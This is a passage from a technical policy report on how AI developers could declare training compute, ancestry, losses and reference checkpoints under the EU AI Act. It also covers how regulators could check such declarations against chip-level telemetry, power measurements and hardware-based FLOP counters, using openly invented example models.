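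The student's total ranges from 0.24 × 10^24 for the last run alone to 11.5 × 10^24 under Casper and colleagues' rules, leaving aside the double count. The total also depends on whether the teacher supplies text or probabilities. If the merged model had generated 4 trillion tokens of training text for the student, Erben and colleagues would leave out the 0.80 × 10^24 because other projects could reuse the text. This distinction is hard to defend, because other projects could also reuse a fixed teacher's probabilities on a fixed text.

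Including the teacher's training in each student's total also means counting it repeatedly when a developer releases several students. Ten students like this one would each have a total of 11.5 × 10^24, or 115 × 10^24 together, but the developer would have used only 20.9 × 10^24. Anyone who added up the declarations to estimate how many chips the developer had would overestimate the number by a factor of more than five.

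### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with legal duties of its own, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. For a dense model whose size doesn't change, a third of the compute corresponds to a third of the tokens. For the base model in the example, that is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.3 trillion tokens.

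A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original's compute. The guidelines then provide two fallback values:

- **If the original has systemic risk:** a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- **If it doesn't:** a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, still gave 10^23 as the current figure for general-purpose models in July 2026.

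The fallback threshold can be far stricter than the ordinary one. If another company had made the code branch, its 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the ordinary threshold of a third of the base's compute. If that company could not estimate the base's compute, the fallback would apply, and the branch would exceed it by a factor of 45. Publishing a base model's parameter and token counts helps developers who build on it, because they can then calculate its compute with the 6ND rule.

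The rule is also unclear for merged models. Each branch is below the 2.6 × 10^24 limit, but together they use 2.7 × 10^24, so whether the merged model exceeds the limit depends on whether a merge counts as one modification or two.

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed that a modifier would also take on the duties for systemic risk if it could be expected to know the original model's compute and its own work brought the combined total above 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines dropped this test. Under them, a company that added 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to the base would bring the total to 10.2 × 10^24 FLOP but would not normally become the provider, because it added less than one third of the base's compute.

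The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), further training by the original developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it uses, so a reader who wants to predict ability needs a separate entry for each version. An outsider that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only its own changes, so the reader also needs the original developer's documents.

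### How a teacher affects its student

None of these totals was designed to predict loss, but Busbridge and colleagues provide a scaling law that predicts a distilled student's loss. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. In one set of experiments, they kept the student the same and varied the teacher's size and training tokens within a fixed compute budget. The student's loss depended on the teacher's loss but not on the combination of size and tokens that produced it.

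A reader can therefore predict the student's loss from its parameter count, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's compute matters only because it helps determine the teacher's loss.

More teacher compute can even make the student worse. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to match, and beyond some point the student's loss rises. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to the difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends on more than their size. But in some of their runs, the student ended up better than its teacher.

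They also found that distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training for the same student compute, but only up to a limit that grows with the size of the student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, it would do better to put all the compute into ordinary training.

That last result is a strong argument against adding the teacher's training to the student's total when predicting ability. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives the example student a loss of 2.03 from its own parameters and tokens. A reader who assumed the student's own run used 11.5 × 10^24 FLOP would infer 192 trillion tokens and a loss of 1.99. At the earlier rate of 3 MMLU points per 0.01 of loss, that 0.04 difference corresponds to about 12 points. The student would probably not reach 1.99, and with 4 trillion tokens it may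 be past the point where distillation helps. This is uncertain because its training is about eight times longer than the longest run in the experiments.

The law covers students that copy the teacher's probabilities during pre-training, but not students that learn from written answers, such as the mathematics model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For those students, the teacher's scores on the relevant tasks are probably more informative than its loss.

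### What merging adds and continued training removes

There is much less evidence on merging. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that merging two models adds their compute together without a proportional gain in ability, but they give no formula for the gain.

The choice of total hardly affects the predicted overall loss. If a reader converts each total for the merged model into tokens and applies the corrected Chinchilla formula, the predicted loss is 1.920 counting only the larger branch and its base, 1.919 counting the base once and both branches, and 1.914 counting the base twice. The first two totals are on opposite sides of the EU threshold, but their predicted losses differ by about 0.001.

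The formula can't predict whether the merged model kept the code branch's programming ability and the language branch's languages. Averaging could weaken both. The developer can find out by running the same tests on both branches and the merged model, which takes very little compute compared with training.

Continued training can also overwrite some of what a model learned earlier, so adding the compute from each stage may overstate its general ability. The loss formula can express this damage as an equivalent number of lost tokens. Suppose the base model's loss on general text rose by 0.005 during 2.5 trillion tokens of training on code. In the corrected formula, that is equivalent to removing 4.1 trillion of the base's 13 trillion tokens, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The code training would add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the declared total but undo the general benefit of more compute than that, even if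 it made the model much better at programming.

The 0.005 is invented. The actual loss depends on the method, including the learning rate, so a fixed discount for older compute would be unreliable. It is better to measure the loss on the same general text before and after the new training.

### Listing the tree instead of a sum

A declaration that lists every ancestor once, with the compute of each stage, lets a regulator calculate the total under any of these rules. It also lets a reader use different facts for different kinds of descent:

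| Link | Compute to list | Other facts a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | Each stage separately | Tokens in each stage; loss on the same general text before and after |
| Pruning | Original training and retraining | Parameters before and after |
| Conversion to a mixture of experts | Dense model once, then later training | Total and active parameters; which experts are copies |
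| Averaging checkpoints | The run once | Which checkpoints the developer averaged |
| Merging | Shared base once, then each branch | Test results for each branch and the merged model |
| Distillation | Student's training, running the teacher and training the teacher, on separate lines | Teacher's loss on the same text; whether the student copied probabilities or learned from written text |

Each ancestor also needs a fixed identifier, so that readers can recognise the same base or teacher model in several declarations. The invented 130-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections would have a short tree, because it started from random weights. Its entry would name the 200-billion-parameter model that wrote its synthetic text.

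Some ancestor models will have incomplete records. If the compute used to train an inherited base is unknown, the effect on the prediction is small, because the declarer has the weights and can measure the base's loss directly. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter base was trained on between 5 and 20 trillion tokens. Its compute could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold, and its predicted loss would vary by 0.019. Measuring the loss removes the uncertainty about it, but doesn't establish whether the base's compute exceeded the legal threshold.

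A teacher model is harder to describe if the developer could use it only through another company's paid service. The developer may not know the teacher's size, and the service may not provide the probabilities needed to calculate its loss. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from context and the market price of compute. For prediction, the developer can give the teacher's name and version, the number of tokens it supplied and its scores on public benchmarks.

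If no estimate is possible, the entry should be "unknown" and the total should be preceded by "at least". A blank entry would look like zero compute, so a model distilled from a very strong teacher would look the same as one that had no teacher.

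## Declaring training loss and results from reference checkpoints

A reader who knows a model's parameters, tokens and ancestry still has to estimate its loss, correcting for repeated text, expert structure and other details, and each correction adds uncertainty. The developer can measure the trained model's loss directly, and that measurement already reflects the design, the data and the training method.

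Bhagia and colleagues predicted how a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens would score on eight benchmarks. When they estimated the model's loss from its parameter and token counts, their predictions were off by an average of 5.9% of the actual score. When they used the measured loss, the average error was 3.7%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the error fell from 16.9% to 7.6%. The remaining error came from predicting the scores from the loss.

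A reader needs reference checkpoints to make that step more reliable, or to predict the capabilities of an unfinished model. These are saved states of the model from partway through training, or smaller models trained in the same way. The developer declares the loss and benchmark scores for each one.

### Making losses comparable

A loss depends on the text used to measure it, so a declaration has to identify that text exactly. It also has to give the loss in bits per byte, which removes most of the tokenizer's effect.

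The text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. Models with equal loss on C4 did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, whichever dataset they had trained on. But at equal loss on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which group looked better. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so its models predict code well without being equally strong elsewhere. It is therefore safer to declare separate losses for general web text, code and each major language.

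The text must also be long enough to measure the loss precisely. Suppose the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5. An average over 100,000 tokens would have a standard error of about 0.008, almost a third of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. With 10 million tokens, the standard error would be about 0.0008. The true standard errors would be somewhat larger, because tokens in the same document are not independent.

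If the test text was in the training data, the model may have memorised parts of it. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.66 bits per byte on new text and 0.20 on text it has memorised. If it has memorised 5% of the test text, its measured loss falls by 0.023 bits per byte. At 4.2 bytes per token, that is 0.067 nats per token, more than twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

Finally, the declaration must state when in training the developer measured the loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run looks worse than a finished model with the same compute. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, lowering the learning rate before measuring the loss cut the squared error of predictions for a larger model by 98%. Bhagia and colleagues faced this problem with the 7-billion-parameter model, whose training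 had stopped at 3.9 trillion tokens of a schedule planned for 5 trillion. To compare it with finished models, they trained the model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate.

The end of pre-training, before any fine-tuning, is the most useful point for comparison. Fine-tuning changes the kind of text a model predicts, so its loss on web pages can rise even as the model becomes more useful. Gains from post-training need separate entries, since Zhang and colleagues found them to be much larger in mathematics than on knowledge tests.

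### Predicting a large model from smaller runs

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is a well-known early example. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Before training ended, it also recorded a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. OpenAI describes both predictions as accurate but gives no numerical error, and outsiders can't repeat the loss measurement without the private code.

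*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method for predicting accuracy on ARC-Challenge. Meta trained small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and related compute to the loss on the correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, using both the small models and its older, larger Llama 2 models, although the Llama 2 models had different training data and a different tokenizer. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. The prediction for it was only slightly too low, but Meta gives no results for other benchmarks.

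Bhagia and colleagues tested a similar method on more benchmarks. They trained a ladder of small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Together, the 16 runs took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run. The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 points for the larger. On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the predictions for both models were within 2 points. Predicting accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step gave an average error of more than 30 points.

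*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, published in December 2025, reports much better results from a different one-step formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. Suppose two reference models score 30% with 10^21 FLOP and 40% with 10^22 FLOP, on a test where guessing scores zero. The formula predicts 59% at 10^24 FLOP and 67% at 10^25. If the second model had scored 41%, the prediction for 10^25 FLOP would be 70%, so a one-point error in a reference score changes the prediction by almost three points.

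The formula's constants came from runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. For runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points on twelve benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. In a separate comparison, the one-step formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The two-step versions often fitted the small runs better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score. A declarer who measures the final loss avoids this error. The simple formula assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, but a longer version with separate terms for N and D relaxes this assumption.

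*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, the network takes the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens, then predicts later scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-curves, even though the S-curves used the true later losses. The network also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters. About 90% of the improvement came from the earlier scores and a more flexible model, and only 10% from the token probabilities, so a record of benchmark scores during training is very useful to a reader.

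| Method | Evidence used | Compute of the target relative to the largest run or point used | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Smaller models | At least 10,000 times | No figure |
| GPT-4, coding | Smaller models | At least 1,000 times | No figure |
| Llama 3 | Models with up to 16 billion parameters | 3,800 times | Slightly too low on one benchmark |
| Model ladder | 16 runs, up to 1.3 billion parameters | About 80 and 200 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
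| One-step formula | Runs with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points |
| Neural predictor | First 20% of the same run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points |

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because the benchmarks and prediction distances differ. The two methods with errors of about 2 points predicted only a short way ahead. The longest-range predictions have the least information about their errors.

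### When equal loss means equal ability

By contrast, Lourie and colleagues found that only 18 of 46 tasks followed a simple trend. On the other 28, scores either fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or had no visible trend. Details of the test also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways.

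However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data mixture have similar ability when their losses are equal. *Small-Scale Experiments*, which calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence, tested it on two transformer designs with up to 134 million parameters. On several easy benchmarks, accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both designs.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a model scores 40% at a loss of 0.75, 36% at 0.72 and 52% at 0.70. No simple formula would have predicted that path, but another model trained on the same data would still score about 36% when its loss reached 0.72. A reader with a reference checkpoint close to the declared loss can use that checkpoint's score as an estimate. A reader with only much weaker checkpoints has to guess the rest of the curve, which is unreliable for irregular tasks.

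The successful studies also worked under more favourable conditions. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks because the results on them were too noisy, and the one-step formula was fitted only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-curve could describe it afterwards.

The reference checkpoints have to be trained on the same data as the declared model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found slightly different curves for models trained on The Pile, a public text collection, and on the same collection without duplicates. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the error of ordinary S-curves was about four times larger on unfamiliar model families than on new runs with familiar data, although those families also differed in size and design. A reader therefore can't safely apply a curve from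 public models to a declared loss.

Changing the data mixture during training causes the same problem within a single run. Half of the last 0.5 trillion tokens for the invented 130-billion-parameter model were code, so its earlier checkpoints may understate how well the finished model programs at a given loss. The developer should declare one checkpoint from just before the change and one from the end of training, and make the same change in the smaller runs.

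### Which runs and checkpoints to declare

A fit needs more points than it has constants. The one-step formula has two constants, a curve from compute to loss has three, the S-curve has four and the Chinchilla formula has five. With only as many points as constants, a curve can usually pass through every point exactly, so the reader can't tell how wrong it is.

The table lists three small runs for the invented model, all with the same 77 tokens per parameter as the full model. Together they use less than 1% of the full model's pre-training compute.

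| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Loss on English web text (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77 billion | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.822 |
| 3.2 billion | 246 billion | 4.7 × 10^21 | 0.755 |
| 10 billion | 769 billion | 4.6 × 10^22 | 0.711 |
| 130 billion | 10 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.660 |

A curve of the form L = E + k/C^γ through the three small runs predicts a loss of 0.658 for the full model, close to the measured 0.660. But if the 10-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.713 instead of 0.711, the prediction would be 0.665. The 0.002 error grows about fourfold in the prediction, where it is equivalent to 0.023 in loss per token, or about 7 MMLU points at the earlier rate of 3 points per 0.01.

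*Small-Scale Experiments* found the same weakness with far more data. Its fits, each based on 128 runs, agreed closely near the measured losses but diverged farther from them, mainly because they gave different values for E, the lowest possible loss. It recommends using a few widely separated model sizes rather than many similar ones, with two for fitting the curve and a third for checking it. If a declaration included a fourth size, the reader could fit all three constants and still keep one run for checking. Each small run should also use a proportionally smaller sample of every source, so that it repeats the data as often as the full run does.

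Checkpoints from the main run are good evidence of how scores change with loss, since Bhagia and colleagues found that unfinished and finished models tended to follow the same S-curve. They are poor evidence of how loss falls with compute, because the developer has not yet lowered the learning rate. Scores can jump between neighbouring checkpoints, so Bhagia and colleagues averaged five checkpoints at a time and discarded the first 10% of each run. A reasonable schedule for the invented model would be 10%, 15%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the tokens, with five neighbouring checkpoints averaged at each point. The 95% point falls just before the change in the mixture.

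The full loss curve is also worth declaring. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the strongest language models had about 66% less error than repeating the last value, and the best curve-fitting method had 62% less. On sparsely logged runs from a public website, every method lost most of its advantage. Those runs also had poorer descriptions, so sparse logs may not be the only cause. Showing the forecasters related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%, which is a good reason to declare the small runs' curves too. No method reliably identified runs that would later fail, so an early declaration can only describe the model the developer expects to get.

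The forecasters worked from averages that each covered 2% of a run, and finer detail did not consistently help. Fifty such averages would therefore be enough for most purposes, as long as the developer calculates them from a complete log.

### Which tests to use and who holds the text

Some benchmarks are much easier to predict than others, and small models can show which ones. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much results varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. The standard deviation was 0.1 points on MMLU and about 1 point on OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions. The prediction errors for the 7-billion-parameter model were 1.3% of the score on MMLU and 10.6% on OpenBookQA. At a true accuracy of 40%, chance alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points with 500 questions and 0.5 points with 10,000.

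Declarers should report the loss on the correct answers as well as the score. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found smoother trends in this loss than in accuracy for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, however, Bhagia and colleagues got better predictions from the loss on general web text, so a declaration should include both losses.

The question format matters for small models because they often can't choose a letter from a printed list of options. In the ladder experiments, this ability appeared only at several billion parameters. An evaluator can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. The declaration should state the format and use the same one for the small runs and the final model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the probabilities of wrong answers also affect the score, so it helps to keep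 the model's probability for every option.

There are three possible holders of the text for measuring loss:

- **The public:** Anyone can repeat the measurement, but the text may be in the training data.
- **The declarer:** A private text can be clean, as OpenAI's code was meant to be, but the reader has to trust the result.
- **The reader or an independent body:** The declarer can't train on a text it has never seen, but someone has to bring the text and the model together.

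The best approach combines checkpoint hashes with losses measured on a new text and a public one. The developer first gives the reader a hash of each checkpoint. This is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the weights. The reader then supplies a text written after the training data's cut-off date, and the developer measures the loss on it under supervision. The reader needs a new text for the next model because the developer has now seen this one. The developer also measures the loss on a public text to check for contamination. If other models do about equally well on both texts but the declared model does much better on the public one, it was probably trained on that text.

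The table shows how the entries for the invented model could look.

| Field | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Test texts | English web text and code, 10 million tokens each, written after January 2026 and held by the regulator; C4 validation text |
| Final loss on English web text | 0.660 bits per byte |
| Point of measurement | End of pre-training, after lowering the learning rate and before fine-tuning |
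| Loss curves | 50 averages for the full run and for each small run |
| Small runs | 1, 3.2 and 10 billion parameters, with 77 tokens per parameter |
| Checkpoints from the main run | At 10%, 15%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of tokens |
| Results for each checkpoint | Score, format, loss on correct answers and variation between neighbouring checkpoints |
| Custody | Regulator received the hashes before releasing the test texts |

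### Favourable and weak checkpoints

A declarer may want its model to look weaker than it is to avoid regulation, or stronger to impress a rival. Reference checkpoints offer several ways to do either. To make the model look weaker, a company could declare a checkpoint from before the learning rate fell, or choose the worst of several neighbouring ones. It could also train the largest of its small runs slightly badly. In the example above, raising that run's loss by 0.002 makes the full model's predicted loss about 0.008 too high.

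Fixing the checkpoint schedule in advance removes much of this freedom, because the declarer can no longer choose which checkpoints to show. A dense loss curve also makes it harder to substitute one checkpoint for another. If a checkpoint is declared to come from 80% of the way through the run, its measured loss should fit the curve at that point.

An inspector can then test a random sample of the saved checkpoints. If 5 of 20 checkpoints have false results, testing 4 gives a 72% chance of finding at least one false result, and testing 8 gives a 95% chance.

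The inspector can also repeat some of the training. At 40% of an H800's 16-bit peak speed, the 1-billion-parameter run would take about 320 chip-hours, or 40 hours on eight chips, and the 10-billion-parameter run would take about 32,000 chip-hours. For the main run, the inspector could start from one saved checkpoint, train on the next 10 billion tokens, and compare the result with the declared curve. That would take about 5,500 chip-hours, a thousandth of the full run, but the inspector would need access to the data and the code.

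Repeated runs rarely match exactly, because small differences in rounding build up. If honest repeats of the 10-billion-parameter run differ by 0.002, an inspector can't detect a deliberate change of that size. Deliberately poor settings are also hard to distinguish from honest mistakes, especially in small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The measured loss of the final model is the best protection against these distortions, since it doesn't depend on the small runs. But it describes only the checkpoint that the developer hands over, and the inspector would need records of the developer's chip use to look for a stronger checkpoint.

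## Checking a completed declaration and estimating capability from it

The two invented declarations below both give a total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. Model A is dense and used almost all of its compute in pre-training. Model B is a mixture of experts whose developer used 28% of the compute for reinforcement learning. Both developers used the same data mixture, tokenizer and test text, and neither used synthetic data or an earlier model.

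| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Total parameters | 400 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 400 billion | 50 billion |
| Experts per layer | None | 384, plus 1 shared; 12 selected for each token |
| Width of the model and of each expert | 16,384; no experts | 9,216 and 1,536 |
| Pre-training tokens | 20.8 trillion | 120 trillion |
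| Unique tokens | 20 trillion | 30 trillion, each seen four times |
| Pre-training compute | 4.99 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33 billion tokens; 0.01 × 10^25 FLOP | Less than 0.01 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning | None | 80 trillion tokens generated, 20 trillion used in updates; 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips | 16,000 H800 | 20,000 H800 |
| Duration | 91 days | 60 days of pre-training, 41 of reinforcement learning |
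| Number format | 16-bit | Mostly 8-bit |
| Utilisation, 16-bit peak | 40% | Pre-training 35%, generation 15%, updates 35% |
| Energy, including servers and cooling | 38 GWh | 49 GWh |
| Final pre-training loss, English web text | 0.649 bits per byte | 0.645 bits per byte |
| Small runs (active parameters: loss) | 3 billion: 0.766; 9 billion: 0.720; 27 billion: 0.689 | 0.33 billion: 0.747; 1 billion: 0.708; 3 billion: 0.681 |
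| MMLU-Pro at 40%, 60% and 80% of pre-training | 64%, 67%, 69% | 71%, 74%, 76% |
| MMLU-Pro after post-training | 72% | 83% |
| MATH Level 5 after post-training | 61% | 97% |
| Held-out reinforcement learning tasks solved | None | 40% at the start; 65%, 75% and 81% after 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Conditions for scores | One attempt, 32,000 tokens, no tools | The same |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Each small run has the same ratio of tokens to active parameters as its full model. Model B's small runs also have the same fraction of parameters active and make the same four passes over the data.

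### Checking the figures against each other

Applying the 6ND rule to the declared parameters and tokens gives 4.99 × 10^25 FLOP for Model A's pre-training, and fine-tuning brings the total to 5.0 × 10^25. For Model B, the rule gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training. Reinforcement learning adds 0.8 × 10^25 for generation and 0.6 × 10^25 for updates, so the total is also 5.0 × 10^25.

Model A's chips could have performed 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP in 91 days at their 16-bit peak, so the declared total implies 40% utilisation, which matches the declared figure. Model B's figures imply 35% utilisation for pre-training and 20% for reinforcement learning. The lower figure is plausible because generation uses chips inefficiently.

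**Energy.** Dividing energy by chip-hours gives an average of 1.1 kilowatts per chip for Model A and 1.0 for Model B. The reader can compare these with a meter reading from the same cluster under a known load. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also calculate chip-hours from energy use and make its own compute estimate.

**Loss.** A curve of the form L = E + k/C^γ through Model A's three small runs predicts a final loss of 0.649, which matches the declared value. Model B's small runs give 0.644, against a declared 0.645. The check is not very precise, since changing the loss of Model A's largest small run by 0.001 moves the prediction by 0.004, but it would catch a large discrepancy. On Model A's curve, a loss of 0.640 would take about 14 times the declared compute, so a declared loss that low would suggest leaked test text or an undeclared, stronger model.

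A false declaration can pass all four checks if its figures are consistently false. Suppose Model A's developer halved the declared tokens, days and energy. The first three checks would still agree, and the expected loss would rise by only about 0.003 bits per byte, less than the error of the loss check. To catch this, the reader needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

### Measuring a run independently

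Small experiments in 2026 tested whether an observer could estimate a run's FLOP from readings taken on the chips, without seeing the code. One used two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and 88 small training workloads. On new workloads, the best version of the estimator had a median error of 10.4%. When the experimenter designed workloads to mislead it, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An estimator with errors of that size would still expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of two in most cases, but results from two chips may not hold for a cluster of 20,000.

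These readings came from the chips' own sensors and software, which the operator could alter. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust. An external power meter avoids this problem but reveals less, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the maximum hidden computation that a meter could not rule out on A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of the chips' full-speed output in the declared format, because hidden work could use a faster format. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which include letting the inspector repeat the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

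It is easier to detect whether any undeclared training took place. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector fitted only to the declared work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. But the detector needs a reference recording that contains only declared work. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. The method could show that Model B's chips did no training after the declared 101 days, but not how many FLOP they performed during those days.

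Chips could also keep their own count. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical part of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip:

1. The processor counts the FLOP that its chip performs.
2. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log with the count for every chip that contributed.
3. The receiving processor keeps the highest count for each chip. It doesn't simply add up totals, because data that went back and forth between two chips would then count twice.
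4. When the finished weights leave the cluster, they carry a signed copy of the log.

For a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes. The processors would also record a hash of any data from outside, so that a developer could not bring in the results of an earlier run without counting them. Petrie and Aarne note that the count could miss work on outputs that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning. Model B's developer discarded 60 trillion of the 80 trillion tokens it generated. If none of that work reached the log, the count would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP too low, or 12% of the headline figure. Their estimates imply that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build such processors into new chips and replace the chips now used in frontier development.

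Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, since scores tend to rise with compute. This check needs no access to the hardware, but it can reveal only very large discrepancies because efficiency varies widely between models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and found wide variation even within one company. After adjusting for release date, they estimate that models at the 90th percentile turned compute into MMLU-Pro scores 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. By comparison, a developer that declared half its true compute would make its model look only twice as efficient as it was.

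An unusually good score can also have other causes. Zhang and colleagues describe a model built on Llama-3.2-1B that scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. They did not establish the cause but mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible explanations for such results.

### Estimating loss and scores one field at a time

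Once the figures have passed these checks, the reader can use them to estimate ability. The table below starts with the headline alone and adds one group of fields at a time. The predicted losses come from the corrected Chinchilla formula. The MMLU-Pro ranges in the first five rows come from a formula that Mertens and colleagues fitted to their data:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = −20.41 + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + d

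Here y is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, and C is the training compute in FLOP. The constant applies to models released between July 2024 and March 2025. The developer's own efficiency, d, ranges from 0.28 to 1.41 across the ten major developers in the study. With the median d of 0.77, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would score 69%. Splitting the 41-fold spread evenly, as a factor of 6.4 in each direction, gives a range of 55–80%. About one model in ten would score below this range and one in ten above it.

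| Fields known | Loss, A | Loss, B | MMLU-Pro, A | MMLU-Pro, B | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline only | 1.860–1.928 | 1.860–1.928 | 50–91% | 50–91% | Published fits; judgement about possible designs |
| Compute for each stage | 1.860–1.915 | 1.863–1.921 | 55–91% | 53–90% | The same |
| Active parameters and tokens | 1.890 | 1.924 | 55–80% | 53–79% | Published fits, if both models are dense |
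| Total parameters and experts | 1.890 | 1.867–1.884 | 55–80% | 65–90% | Published fits, far beyond the tested range |
| Unique tokens | 1.890 | 1.867–1.887 | 55–80% | 65–90% | The same |
| Measured loss and checkpoint scores | 0.649 bits per byte | 0.645 bits per byte | 66–74% | 73–81% | Measurement; judgement about the error |

When a declaration gives only the headline compute figure, the lowest loss in the estimated range assumes a mixture-of-experts model that reduces the compute needed about 17-fold, the most that Tian and colleagues' formula allows. The highest loss assumes a dense model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, with only half of the headline compute spent on pre-training. A more unusual design could fall outside the range.

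Declaring the **compute for each stage** rules out the possibility that half of the headline figure went to something other than pre-training. It hardly narrows the range, because the reader still doesn't know how either developer divided the pre-training compute between parameters and tokens.

**Active parameters and tokens.** If the reader assumes that both models are dense, Model A looks clearly better. It has 52 tokens per parameter, and its predicted loss is only 0.002 above the minimum for a dense model at this compute. Model B has 2,400 tokens per active parameter and looks like a small, heavily overtrained model. The two MMLU-Pro ranges remain almost the same because the regression uses only total compute.

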